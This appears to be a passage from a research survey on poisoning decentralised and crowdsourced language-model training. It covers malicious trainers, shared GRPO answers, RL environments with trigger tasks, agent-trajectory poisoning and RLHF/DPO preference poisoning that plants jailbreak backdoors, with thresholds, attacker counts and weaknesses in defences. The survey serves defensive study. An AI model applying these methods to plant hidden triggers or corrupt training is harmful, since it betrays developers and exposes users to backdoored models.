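The audits achieve little without the penalties, because they stop only 9% of malicious steps. With half the trainers malicious, τ = 5 and π = 10, the backdoor is still present about 99.9% of the time under the formula. But as caught trainers lose selection weight, honest trainers carry out a growing share of the steps. Seddik and colleagues prove that the malicious trainers' chance of selection, and with it the attack's chance of success, tends to zero as training continues. They do not prove how long this takes, but in their simulations of the chain with half the trainers malicious, the attack's success collapsed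 within 1,000 steps.

They also trained a real model, the small image classifier ResNet-18, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 simulated trainers, half of them malicious. After 10,000 steps, the attack succeeded 99.52% of the time with honest training as the only protection and 7.20% of the time with audits and penalties. Accuracy on clean images was about 80% in both cases. They put the added computing time at 2.76%.

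The speed of this collapse is hard to reconcile with the stated settings. Each malicious trainer initially gets one step in 100, and the audits catch it on 9% of those steps, or about once in 1,100 steps overall. If it loses a fifth of its weight each time, the malicious trainers' combined share of the work falls from 50% to about 46% after 1,000 steps and to roughly a quarter after 10,000. Seddik and colleagues estimated that this backdoor needed two malicious steps to plant and 28 honest ones to remove. By their formulas, the backdoor should then still be present more than 99% of the time. Perhaps the researchers penalised all the malicious trainers whenever an audit caught one. That would reduce the group's share much faster, but a real owner would not know which trainers belonged to the group.

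### How realistic the assumptions are

The experiment only simulated audits, using a program that caught malicious updates 90% of the time. Seddik and colleagues attribute that figure to their earlier method, *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025), which saves up to 70% of the cost of an audit by recomputing only the model's last layers. They tested PoTS on fine-tuning language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and it requires the trainer and auditor to have identical hardware. The results measure how far a malicious trainer's parameters drift from the auditor's, but not what percentage of attacks the method would catch. Checking only the final layer worked less well on one of the four models, and adding a few more layers helped. The later paper's model also assumes that audits never flag honest trainers, who would otherwise lose weight too.

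An auditor needs to know which examples a contributor was supposed to use. The auditor can know this when the organiser hands out the data, but not in federated learning, where participants keep their own data. The training method must also be fixed, which it was not in Covenant-72B. If it had been, fully recomputing 10% of the updates averaged into the model would have taken about 1.7 contributors' worth of hardware. At Cruz's estimate of $50 an hour per contributor, that hardware would have cost roughly $190,000 for the whole run, which is modest for a project of that size.

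Most large runs average updates from many contributors instead of giving each step to one trainer. Averaging dilutes a malicious update, but it also means that few rounds are free of them. If a tenth of contributors are malicious and each round averages 17 updates, only about one round in six would contain no malicious update. The formulas don't cover this case, but auditing can still work. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) describes a system in which all participants train at the same time on public data. A robust averaging rule limits what an attacker can do in one step, and randomly chosen participants recompute others' gradients to catch attacks that build up over many steps.

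Seddik and colleagues use a fixed set of trainers, so a penalised trainer stays penalised for the rest of the run. In a run that anyone can join, a penalised attacker could return under a new name with full weight, unless joining was expensive.

Random audits also depend on the attacker not knowing when training will end. Seddik and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew could wait until the final steps, leaving no time for honest training to remove the backdoor. Open projects would struggle to keep the end date secret, since contributors often know how much data the organisers plan to use. But an owner could run the last steps itself. Seddik and colleagues estimate that 28 honest steps would push this backdoor's success rate below 50%. That is under 0.3% of the 10,000 steps, so it would take less compute than the audits.

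Audits therefore matter most for backdoors that do not fade so easily, such as the one that Ersoy and colleagues planted through a pipeline. For such a backdoor, π could be very large, and the owner would need to catch the attacker before the backdoor took hold. Auditing 10% of steps is a poor way to do this if planting the backdoor takes only a few steps.

### Correct computation and clean data

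Even a perfect audit shows only that the contributor carried out the instructions. If the organiser's collection contains poisoned documents, honest contributors will train on them and still pass every audit. Two honest trainers in Verde would produce identical poisoned models, so the referee would have no dispute to settle. Seddik and colleagues note in the PoTS paper that their check cannot detect an attack if the trainer truthfully declares its training data. Checks on generated completions, such as TOPLOC, are similarly limited because they confirm which model generated an answer, not whether the answer is harmless.

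An audit stops a contributor from secretly replacing clean data with poisoned data. This protection is valuable if the organiser has inspected the data, but nobody can read trillions of tokens of web text. If contributors supply the examples themselves, an auditor who repeats the training will reproduce the effect of any poison rather than detect it.

A reliable record of the data can still help after training. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) save a fingerprint of the model and the data at every step, then replay a random sample of steps to check that the trainer was honest. For a model of two billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. A verifier with access to the training data can check whether the model trained on a particular document. The record doesn't help detect poison, but if someone later discovers that a document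 was poisoned, the developer can find out which models were trained on it.

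## Shared answers in decentralised reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, outsiders can leave the training steps to someone else and send only completions. A malicious participant then has no direct access to the shared parameters, but the text it sends becomes training material for everyone.

This arrangement suits scattered computers because answers are much smaller than model updates. An answer of 5,000 tokens takes up about 20 kilobytes, while the parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 62 gigabytes. Participants also write their answers independently, so slow machines don't hold up fast ones. They have to download new parameters as training proceeds, but they can keep answering with a slightly outdated copy while they wait. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) tested delays of up to four training steps on a small model, which learned as well as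 it did without a delay. In the paper's main runs, generating answers took about four times as much computation as training on them, so outsiders could do most of the computation.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Most projects of this kind use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a grader scores each one. In mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer then gets an advantage,

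A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is its reward, μ is the mean reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose a group has four answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. If only one of the four is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and the others have −0.58. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

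*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO with rule-based rewards as essentially robust to preference-data poisoning, because training uses no outside preference labels. However, outsiders can still supply the answers or the questions.

### One score for every token

GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an answer. A grader that checks only the final result therefore rewards everything else in a correct answer too.

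Suppose one of the two correct answers in the group above came from a malicious participant and opens with an irrelevant phrase. That answer has an advantage of +1. The three answers without the phrase have advantages of +1, −1 and −1, which add up to −1. The phrase is therefore associated with success, and training makes it more probable even though it played no part in the grading. Honest participants train on the answer as if their own model had written it. Once their models start using the phrase, their own correct answers can reinforce it further.

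In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) exploited this weakness in what they believe are the first attacks on decentralised GRPO. In their main experiments, four participants each trained a copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and shared their answers. One participant was malicious and produced 25% of the completions. The tasks were school-level maths word problems and maths questions that the model had to solve by writing a Python program.

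The attacker's completions earned full marks but also demonstrated an unwanted behaviour. The table shows how far each behaviour spread to the honest participants' models within 100 iterations, averaged over five repetitions, and whether either of two defences stopped it.

| Planted behaviour | Effect on honest models | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed, irrelevant phrase | In nearly 100% of answers within about 40 iterations | Stopped | Stopped |
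| The claim that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Not stopped | Learned at first, then unlearned |
| A call to the attacker's code library | In more than 50% of answers | Stopped | Stopped |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The false-sum attack might have scored higher under a looser definition of success, because some answers that didn't count gave 2 + 2 as 3 or 6. The code attack did worse partly because models could often solve a problem without any of the four arithmetic functions in the attacker's library. The honest models' rewards also fell noticeably during that attack, which could have alerted an organiser.

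Blagoev and colleagues tried withholding the answer key from participants in two attacks, and it didn't help in either. The attacker could usually work out the right answers with the model's help. A penalty for moving too far from the original model did little to stop the planted phrase and slowed honest learning.

### How large the malicious share must be

A simple case shows why a modest share can be enough. Suppose a fraction s of a group's answers are malicious and correct, while all the honest answers are wrong. Each malicious answer then has an advantage of √((1 − s)/s), and their combined weight in the group is

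s × √((1 − s)/s) = √(s(1 − s)).

The malicious answers have a weight of 0.5 when they make up 50% of the answers, 0.4 at 20% and 0.1 at 1%. Cutting their share from 50% to 20% therefore reduces the attacker's influence by only a fifth. As honest models improve, more of their answers also earn full marks, so the attacker needs a larger share to have the same effect.

The experiments showed that the division of work also matters. When all participants answered the same questions, the planted phrase failed to spread at very low malicious shares. When the false sum was tested, each participant answered its own questions, and a smaller malicious share hardly weakened the attack. A participant who writes every answer to its own questions faces no competing answers, however many honest participants join. The attacker could also choose questions where the sum came up naturally. As in the federated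 digit experiment, the attacker had to outweigh only the honest material relevant to the behaviour it wanted.

Larger models gave limited protection. Blagoev and colleagues repeated the attacks on models with three billion parameters and report success rates above 50% after just 20 iterations. Most attacks took longer to succeed than on the smaller models, but the code attack worked about as well. The attack on answer length became much more effective, perhaps because the larger models were better at writing long explanations. Three billion parameters is still small, and models that already solve most of their training questions would be harder to attack.

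### Checking tokens and asking a judge

The first defence applies when honest participants all hold the same model. Each runs the incoming answers through its own copy and checks that every token was among the 50 most probable at that point. This takes a single pass through the model, which is much quicker than generating the answer. The check caught the planted phrase and the code library because the model would have been very unlikely to produce them. It missed the false sum, probably because "5" is among the 50 most probable continuations of "2 + 2 =". It also missed the long answers, which the attacker had generated with the shared model and then selected for length.

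A stricter version would require participants to use published random seeds and the reproducible arithmetic developed for Gensyn's Verde system. Anyone could then regenerate an answer exactly and reject a submission that differed at all. Blagoev and colleagues expect this to be a perfect defence where it is available, but they did not build it. It can't work if participants train different models, as some decentralised projects allow.

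The other defence does not need a shared model. A separate language model, the judge, checks whether each answer is correct and free of irrelevant or malicious content. If an answer fails this check, its reward is set to zero. The choice of judge greatly affected how many answers passed.

| Judge | False sums accepted | Planted phrases accepted | Good honest answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, with written reasoning | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
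| 14 billion, verdict only | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion, with written reasoning | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion, with written reasoning | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

The judge that did best against the planted phrase also rejected a quarter of the good answers. The largest judge was excellent at arithmetic but let through more than a third of the planted phrases, often with no mention in its reasoning that they were irrelevant. Blagoev and colleagues also had the model in training judge the answers. It soon accepted everything, because GRPO rewarded it only for solving problems, not for recognising malicious text.

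Neither defence stopped the needlessly long answers. A long answer can be correct, relevant and typical of the model, so length is almost the only thing that distinguishes a malicious one from an honest one. Blagoev and colleagues recommend a length limit suited to the task. Their other results probably overstate how well the defences work, since none of the attackers tried to get past them. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might be able to manipulate the judge with text written for that purpose.

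### Visible faults and hidden ones

An organiser could find the behaviour these attacks produce by reading the model's ordinary answers. Nearly all of them contain the phrase, and the extra length shows up in the cost of running the model. The false sum appears only when a question calls for it, but such questions are common, and the honest models did much worse on them than usual. The library call is visible in the code, but an organiser may not recognise its significance. The library in the experiment did harmless arithmetic, but in a real attack its owner could add malicious code to it after the model's release.

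None of this requires a secret trigger, so the results don't show that shared answers can plant a hidden backdoor like the one in the pipeline experiment. That would be harder for a participant who supplies only answers, because a trigger has to appear in the question, and the participant can't add one if the organiser chooses the questions. This protection is lost when outsiders also write the tasks.

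### INTELLECT-2 and its checks

Over two weeks in 2025, Prime Intellect used outsiders' completions to train a much larger model, the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2, starting from the existing reasoning model QwQ-32B. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval and generate answers to mathematics and coding problems. The company's report thanks 18 contributors of computing power, most of them only by online handle. Outsiders did not train their own copies of the model, as participants in the Gensyn experiments had. Trusted machines calculated all the updates from batches of 4,096 answers, 16 to each of 256 problems.

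The finished model scored slightly higher than QwQ-32B in mathematics and coding, with 78.8% against 76.6% on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. It scored slightly lower on a test of following instructions.

The organisers checked outsiders' work with TOPLOC, a method designed to detect whether a contributor has run the model they claim to have run (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, *TOPLOC*, 2025). For each token, a language model's last layer produces a list of several thousand numbers. Every 32 tokens, the contributor's machine takes the 128 largest numbers, with their positions in the list, and packs them into a fingerprint of 258 bytes. It sends the fingerprints with the answer.

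The validator runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the resulting numbers with those in the contributor's fingerprint. Checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating, because the validator can process all the tokens at once, while the contributor had to generate them one after another. The comparison allows for rounding differences between machines, and the fingerprint uses large numbers because these differences affect them least.

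Ong and colleagues tested the method on models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and it made no errors. When the contributor and validator used the same model on different hardware or software, at most 28 of the 128 numbers differed in their exponents, which give their approximate size. When someone had secretly added instructions to the prompt, at least 67 differed, even when the addition was only a few words telling the model to praise tacos. The cut-off was between these figures. Ong and colleagues warn that subtler changes, such as very light fine-tuning, would be much harder to detect.

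TOPLOC also has a gap that matters for poisoning: it shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A contributor could have a cheaper model write an answer and use the right one only to calculate the fingerprints. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore checked the probabilities of the chosen tokens, because text from another model tends to contain too many tokens to which the right model assigns low probability. They also checked that answers had not ended prematurely, since a contributor could save money by stopping early.

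Contributors couldn't choose their own problems. A formula assigned them problems based on each machine's address and the current step, and the validator could repeat the calculation. Jaghouar and colleagues introduced this rule to stop contributors from picking easy problems. It also removes the freedom to choose questions, which had helped the false sum spread.

The validators checked a random sample of the submitted files, usually within a minute. If a file failed, the trainer did not use it, and the system removed the contributor from the run and "slashed" it, a blockchain term for confiscating a deposit.

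These measures mainly target contributors who want payment without doing the work. Jaghouar and colleagues describe no experiment in which a contributor tried to implant a behaviour. The probability check would probably catch answers written entirely by another model, but it looks at the overall pattern of probabilities, so it is looser than Blagoev and colleagues' check of every token. The contributors' machines also ran the model's code against the tests and reported the rewards. The safeguard described for these rewards is that they must fall within set bounds, but a false reward could also fall within them.

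Each prompt specified a target length, and the grader subtracted 0.0003 from the reward for every token above or below it, so a correct answer 1,000 tokens over the target earned 0.7 instead of 1. The penalty was meant to let users control how long the model reasons, but it would also have discouraged needlessly long answers. By the end of the run, the model had not learned to keep closely to the targets.

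### Tasks and graders written by outsiders

Reinforcement learning also needs environments. An environment is a set of tasks with a grader and whatever the model needs to act, such as a simulated website or a place to run code. In August 2025, Prime Intellect opened its Environments Hub, where anyone can publish an environment, and offered payments for those it wanted most. Its announcement, *Environments Hub* (2025), says the company intended to use many crowdsourced environments to train its next model, INTELLECT-3. By 2026, Prime Intellect counted more than 2,500 environments from over 400 contributors and was making them available to developers who adapt Nvidia's Nemotron models.

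Other companies are also sharing this work. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) describes a common tool for building environments. The committee that oversees it includes Nvidia and Meta's PyTorch team.

Whoever writes an environment controls its questions and can put a trigger in them. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is enough to plant a hidden backdoor even if the grader is honest. The attack added 200 poisoned tasks to sets of roughly 8,000 to 13,000 ordinary ones in mathematics, science or coding, so between 1.5% and 2.4% of the tasks were malicious. Each poisoned task combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request and a trigger. A model that refused the request also failed to give the answer the grader checked for and received no reward, while a model that complied and solved the problem received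 the full reward. GRPO therefore trained the model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present.

After training on the mathematics set, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters complied with 64% to 76% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. Models trained only on the clean tasks complied with 11% to 26%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as safe as the clean ones and just as good at mathematics. An organiser watching the average reward would have seen nothing unusual. The same 200 poisoned tasks were about equally effective in training sets of different sizes.

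Guo and colleagues also planted backdoors through supervised fine-tuning for comparison. This took only about 50 examples, but it made the models less safe without the trigger and weaker at other tasks, so testers would have been more likely to notice. Two backdoor defences cut the success rate of the fine-tuned backdoors to between 24% and 29%, but left the rate for the reinforcement learning backdoors at 57% and 61%.

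The attack's triggers are long instructions rather than single words, which Guo and colleagues concede makes them easier to detect. The harmful requests would also look out of place in a set of mathematics problems, so an organiser who screened the tasks might find them before training.

An attacker may not need to submit a task. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that learn from records of a stronger agent using websites and software tools. The attacker placed instructions to leak private data in some of the pages or tool outputs that the stronger agent came across. When the stronger agent obeyed, its actions became training examples for the weaker one. In a customer service test, 5% of the records were poisoned, and after supervised fine-tuning the weaker agent leaked data in 100% of tasks when it met the same instructions again. In a web browsing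 test, 2.3% of the records were poisoned and the rate was 92%.

The trigger was the malicious instruction itself, so the effect is less like a secret backdoor than these figures suggest. Agents that had not trained on the poisoned records already obeyed the instruction 17% and 41% of the time, and training on those records made this existing weakness much worse. Screening the records helped somewhat in the browsing test, where the best of four safety models flagged 69% of the poisoned examples and no clean ones. It still missed more than 350 poisoned examples, and Boisvert and colleagues had found in a related experiment that 225 could be enough to have some effect.

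They also tested whether later reinforcement learning would remove a backdoor. They ran GRPO on 200 clean tasks, starting with a customer service agent that had been fine-tuned on directly poisoned examples. The agent's task success rate rose from 35% to 45%, but the backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time. As in the pipeline experiment, the clean training never contained the trigger. Even if the malicious behaviour had appeared, a grader that checked only whether the agent had completed the task would not have penalised it.

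*Fox in the Henhouse* (2026) reports a similar danger in older forms of reinforcement learning, where agents often practise with or against agents that other people have trained. Malicious agents corrupted 3% of the training data through their behaviour alone, and the resulting backdoor's success rate peaked above 90%. The agents were not language models, so the 3% figure is a poor guide to how much data an attacker would need to corrupt in a run like INTELLECT-2.

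None of these experiments on language models tampered with a grader, although whoever writes an environment normally writes its grader too. A grader that gave extra reward for harmful behaviour could teach that behaviour directly, without attaching it to a correct answer. But when the grader is ordinary code, the organiser can read it before training starts, which is far easier than finding malice in a list of parameter changes. This inspection is not possible when the grader is a reward model, whose standards come from people's recorded preferences.

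## Paid annotators who mislabel preferences

Many of the people whose preferences shape a reward model are paid workers the developer has never met. If some of them deliberately mark the worse answer as better, the damage can pass from the reward model to the chat model. Experiments since 2023 have measured how many false comparisons it takes to corrupt each model, and the chat model has usually been much harder to corrupt.

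### From comparisons to a chat model

For each prompt p, a language model writes two answers and an annotator chooses one. The reward model r gives every answer a number, and training adjusts it to reduce

loss = −log σ(r(p, chosen) − r(p, rejected)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Applied to the gap between the two scores, σ gives the reward model's estimate of how likely a person is to prefer the chosen answer.

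Suppose a safe answer scores 2 and a harmful one scores 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the safe answer is σ(1), or 73%. If the annotator chooses the safe answer, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap, with a gradient of size 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the annotator chooses the harmful answer, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient of size 0.73. In this example, the gradient from a false label is almost three times as large as the gradient from a true one.

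Honest comparisons outweigh malicious ones if there are enough of them. If 95% of comparisons of some kind favour the safe answer and 5% favour the harmful one, the loss is lowest when σ of the reward gap is 95%, so the reward model clearly prefers the safe answer. A trigger removes this protection because, if only malicious annotators put it in their prompts, every comparison that contains it favours the harmful answer, however few there are.

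To train the chat model on these scores, developers usually use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model).

The KL term measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model, which comes from supervised fine-tuning, and β sets how large the penalty is for moving. Without this penalty, the model tends to end up producing nonsense that scores well.

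### A jailbreak backdoor from false labels

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to plant a backdoor that would make a chat model comply with any harmful request. They used a public Anthropic data set of about 42,500 comparisons, for which annotators had written prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and then marked the less harmful of two replies. To simulate an attacker, Rando and Tramèr added a trigger word to the prompts in randomly chosen comparisons and swapped the labels. They trained LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

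The table shows how often the reward models gave the safer answer the higher score.

| Malicious share of comparisons | 7 billion, no trigger | 7 billion, trigger | 13 billion, no trigger | 13 billion, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
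| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, reduced accuracy on triggered prompts from about 75% to 44%, averaged over the two model sizes. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed, so ordinary tests would have missed the attack.

Random guessing would score 50%, so at 0.5% poisoning the reward models only slightly preferred harmful answers. The 7-billion-parameter model is right 73% of the time without the trigger, so it would score about 27% if the trigger reversed all its judgments. It came close to that at 5% poisoning, which explains why doubling the poisoning to 10% had almost no further effect.

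The chat models were more resistant. Rando and Tramèr trained them with PPO and compared their answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, using a clean reward model to judge harm. At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared only once about 5% of the comparisons were malicious, and it was stronger at 10%. Answers to prompts without the trigger stayed about as safe as before.

Some changes lowered the threshold. At 3%, the backdoor failed after one pass through the prompts. It worked after two, but less well than at 5%. An attack restricted to prompts about murder also worked at 3% but had little effect on other harmful subjects.

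### Why the chat model resists

In theory, PPO has an exact best solution. If the reward model scores compliance higher than refusal by some gap, then

odds of complying after training = odds before × e^(gap/β).

Suppose the starting model complies with 1% of harmful requests that contain the trigger. Compliance rises to 7% if the reward model scores harmful answers only slightly higher than harmless ones (gap/β = 2), and to 92% if it scores them much higher (gap/β = 7). A reward model can therefore get most triggered comparisons wrong, but by margins too small to corrupt the chat model. Rando and Tramèr did find that their reward models made wrong judgments with more confidence as the share of poison rose.

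Real training may also fall short of this solution. In PPO, the model learns from its own answers, which the attacker can't label. A model that almost never complies is almost never rewarded for complying. At a malicious share of 0.5%, the trigger also appears in only one prompt in 200. Another reason, Rando and Tramèr suggest, is that this kind of training has to tolerate wrong labels because human annotators disagree so often.

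The attack depends on how the developer organises the work. Rando and Tramèr assumed that both stages would use the same prompts, as in Anthropic's original project. If the developer used fresh prompts for PPO, the trigger would never appear there and the model would not be trained to respond to it. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that the same annotator writes the prompt and ranks the answers. An annotator who only ranks answers to other people's prompts can't insert a trigger word. Rando and Tramèr point out that separating the two jobs could improve robustness, but they did not test it.

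They also assumed that nobody checks the labels. Looking for harmful prompts would not expose the attacker, because this kind of data is supposed to contain them.

### Longer answers and favourable mentions

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, considered an annotator who can only change rankings and wants the model to write longer answers, which cost more to produce. The researchers mislabelled 5% of the comparisons in a safety data set and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. When they chose the comparisons for their effect on length, the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and 73.1% of answers were longer than the clean model's. When they chose comparisons roughly at random, 57.1% were longer, which is a weak effect because two clean models trained separately would presumably each write the longer answer about half the time.

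The selected version also did less damage to safety. Harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% for the random version. But selecting the comparisons required access to the whole data set, which a single annotator would not normally have.

In a variant of the attack, the trigger was an ordinary feature of many questions. The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one to 70.2% of the questions with this feature and 54.4% of the others. An annotator may therefore be able to plant a backdoor without writing any prompts, though this backdoor affected only the length of answers.

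*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied attackers who want a model to praise or criticise a company or group. The attackers used no trigger and added comparisons, equal to 1–5% of the original data, in which the preferred answer mentioned the target in the desired tone. The researchers had an 11-billion-parameter model write 32 answers to each prompt, then trained it on the one that the reward model scored highest. They used this method, repeated three times, instead of PPO.

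The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 cases, where success meant that at least 10% of the final answers contained the desired mention. In ten of the twelve cases involving positive mentions, at least 95% of answers praised the target, even when the prompt was unrelated to it. Any user would notice praise that frequent. Negative mentions were harder to produce.

| Study | Goal | Malicious share of comparisons | Result in the chat model |
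|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger | About 5% | Backdoor works in both model sizes |
| Wang and colleagues | Longer answers | 5%, selected | 73.1% of answers longer than the clean model's |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Praise or criticism of a target | 1% or 4.6%, depending on the data set | Success in 18 of 24 cases |

The attackers in *Best-of-Venom* had more power than a typical paid annotator, because they wrote the answers as well as the labels. The scenario fits a developer who downloads public preference data. One of the two data sets came from votes on Reddit, where contributors don't need to pass a hiring process.

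### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the shortcut that skips the reward model, uses the same loss but replaces each answer's reward with

β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model).

DPO training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. False labels act on the chat model directly, so one might expect DPO to be easier to poison.

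Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested this with the same Anthropic data and three models of about seven billion parameters. When they chose which comparisons to poison at random, they had to poison 4% to 5% of the data to plant the backdoor, about as much as Rando and Tramèr had needed with PPO. When they used a cleanly trained copy of the model to find the most influential comparisons, 0.5% was enough. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of a Llama 2 model on a scale from 1 to 5, and the model scored 3.42 with 0.5% of selected poison and 3.43 with 4% of random poison.

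A hired annotator would struggle to select the most influential comparisons, because doing so requires a copy of the model after clean training and the comparisons differ from one model to another. Those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models. The 0.5% figure is best read as what an insider might manage.

Without a trigger, the attack needed about 25% of the data even with selected comparisons. Honest annotators label the same kinds of prompts, so the attacker has to outweigh them.

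Theory points the same way. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed DPO for a simplified class of models, in which each answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that an attacker who wants training to end at a particular target model must flip at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

labels, where g is the gradient of the clean loss at the target, added up over all comparisons. If the data set doubles in size and its composition stays the same, g roughly doubles and so does the minimum number of flips. What matters for this attacker is therefore a share of the data, whereas for poisoned pre-training text it may be a fixed number of documents. The theorem covers changes to existing labels and not new prompts that contain a trigger, which honest data do nothing to oppose.

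*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of DPO, covered 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one test, 3% of the comparisons were designed to teach the model to mention a certain brand or political subject when a trigger was present. The average increase in mentions ranged from less than one percentage point to 82 points across models. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger model was more resistant.

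In a second test, 5% of the comparisons trained the models to become worse in some respect when the trigger was present. Scores for helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on a scale of about 100, but scores for honesty fell by less than 12, so some kinds of misbehaviour are evidently much easier to plant than others.

Fu and colleagues also found that the logarithm of the number of mentions rises linearly with the malicious share. By their fitted line for Llama-3 with eight billion parameters, one of the brands appears in 0.06% of triggered answers with no poison, 0.25% with 1% poison and 4.5% with 3%. They conclude that even a little poison can change a model dramatically, but these figures suggest otherwise, because the effect grows steeply from almost nothing.

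A more recent result is less alarming. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO to train models with 2.8 and 7 billion parameters to criticise AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned the preference from the poisoned comparisons, but it carried over only partly to their written answers, even though 10% of the comparisons were malicious. The paper suggests this is because DPO rewards a model for preferring one answer to another, which doesn't necessarily make it likely to write the preferred one.

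### When attackers also reach the fine-tuning data

In their main experiments, Rando and Tramèr also included the poisoned examples in the supervised fine-tuning data. They say they did this for simplicity and that the attack works without it. A June 2026 study gives reason to doubt that the attack generally works without this step.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* examined the stages of post-training separately, using Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning used 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the models to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those refusals (2%) made the fine-tuned models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Training on clean preferences afterwards, with either PPO or DPO, brought that rate close to zero.

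Poisoning only the reward model's data also failed. With 5% of the comparisons malicious, the share that had worked for Rando and Tramèr, the chat model almost never complied. But when the attacker poisoned both the refusals and the comparisons, the backdoor survived PPO in the larger models. The smallest Qwen model resisted the backdoor even when 10% of the comparisons were malicious. The chart comparing the two stages is labeled with this model's name, which must be a mistake, but a separate analysis of Llama-3 shows the same pattern.

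The formula for PPO's best solution helps explain why each attack depends on the other. Suppose poisoned fine-tuning has raised compliance on triggered prompts to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. A clean reward model that scores refusals much higher than compliance, with a reward gap of −7 after dividing by β, reduces compliance to 0.8%. If the poisoned reward model scores both equally, compliance stays at 90%. Once fine-tuning is poisoned, the attacker therefore only has to stop the reward model from scoring refusals higher, without having to make it score harmful compliance higher.

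DPO needed less poison. On the smallest model, poisoning only the comparisons produced an attack success rate of 93% when 1.5% of them were malicious and 100% when 2% were. If the attacker had also poisoned 0.5% of the refusals, poisoning 1% of the comparisons was enough to reach 100%. A clean round of DPO between fine-tuning and PPO largely removed the backdoor that the fine-tuning data had planted, and poisoned rewards could not restore it.

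The 5% figure therefore holds for Rando and Tramèr's experiment but is not a general threshold. With a separate reward model, poisoning 5% may achieve almost nothing unless the attacker also has access to the fine-tuning data. With DPO, between 1% and 2% can be enough, although the attack in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* had limited success at 10%. The figure is also weak evidence about very large models, because the jailbreak experiments stop at 13 billion parameters. The only test at 32 billion measured how often the model mentioned brands and political subjects and how much its quality dropped.

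### How many annotators an attacker needs

Suppose 1,000 annotators each label the same number of comparisons. If malicious annotators mislabel everything they handle, poisoning 0.5% of the data takes five of them and poisoning 5% takes 50. Poisoning the 1% to 2% that sufficed with DPO takes 10 to 20. For a data set the size of Anthropic's, each person would label about 43 comparisons.

Five annotators could be a group of friends or one person with five accounts. An individual would find it much harder to recruit 50, but a company that supplied a twentieth of the workforce could provide them all, and in each case the attacker would be paid for the work.

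These are minimum numbers. If each malicious annotator mislabels only a tenth of their comparisons, to look more like an honest one, the attacker needs 50 people to mislabel 0.5% of all comparisons and 500 to mislabel 5%. The numbers would be smaller if a few people labeled most of the comparisons.

### Dividing the work

The cheapest defences split up the work. A developer can have one person write the prompt and another rank the answers, use separate prompts for PPO, and obtain fine-tuning examples and preferences from different suppliers. The 2026 study on successive stages supports this last measure, because neither attack worked alone with PPO. Baumgärtner and colleagues reached the same conclusion by using a clean reward model to select among poisoned chat models' answers. It rarely selected answers that mentioned the target until most of the available answers did. They did not retrain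 the chat model on these selections, so the benefit over a full training run could be larger or smaller.

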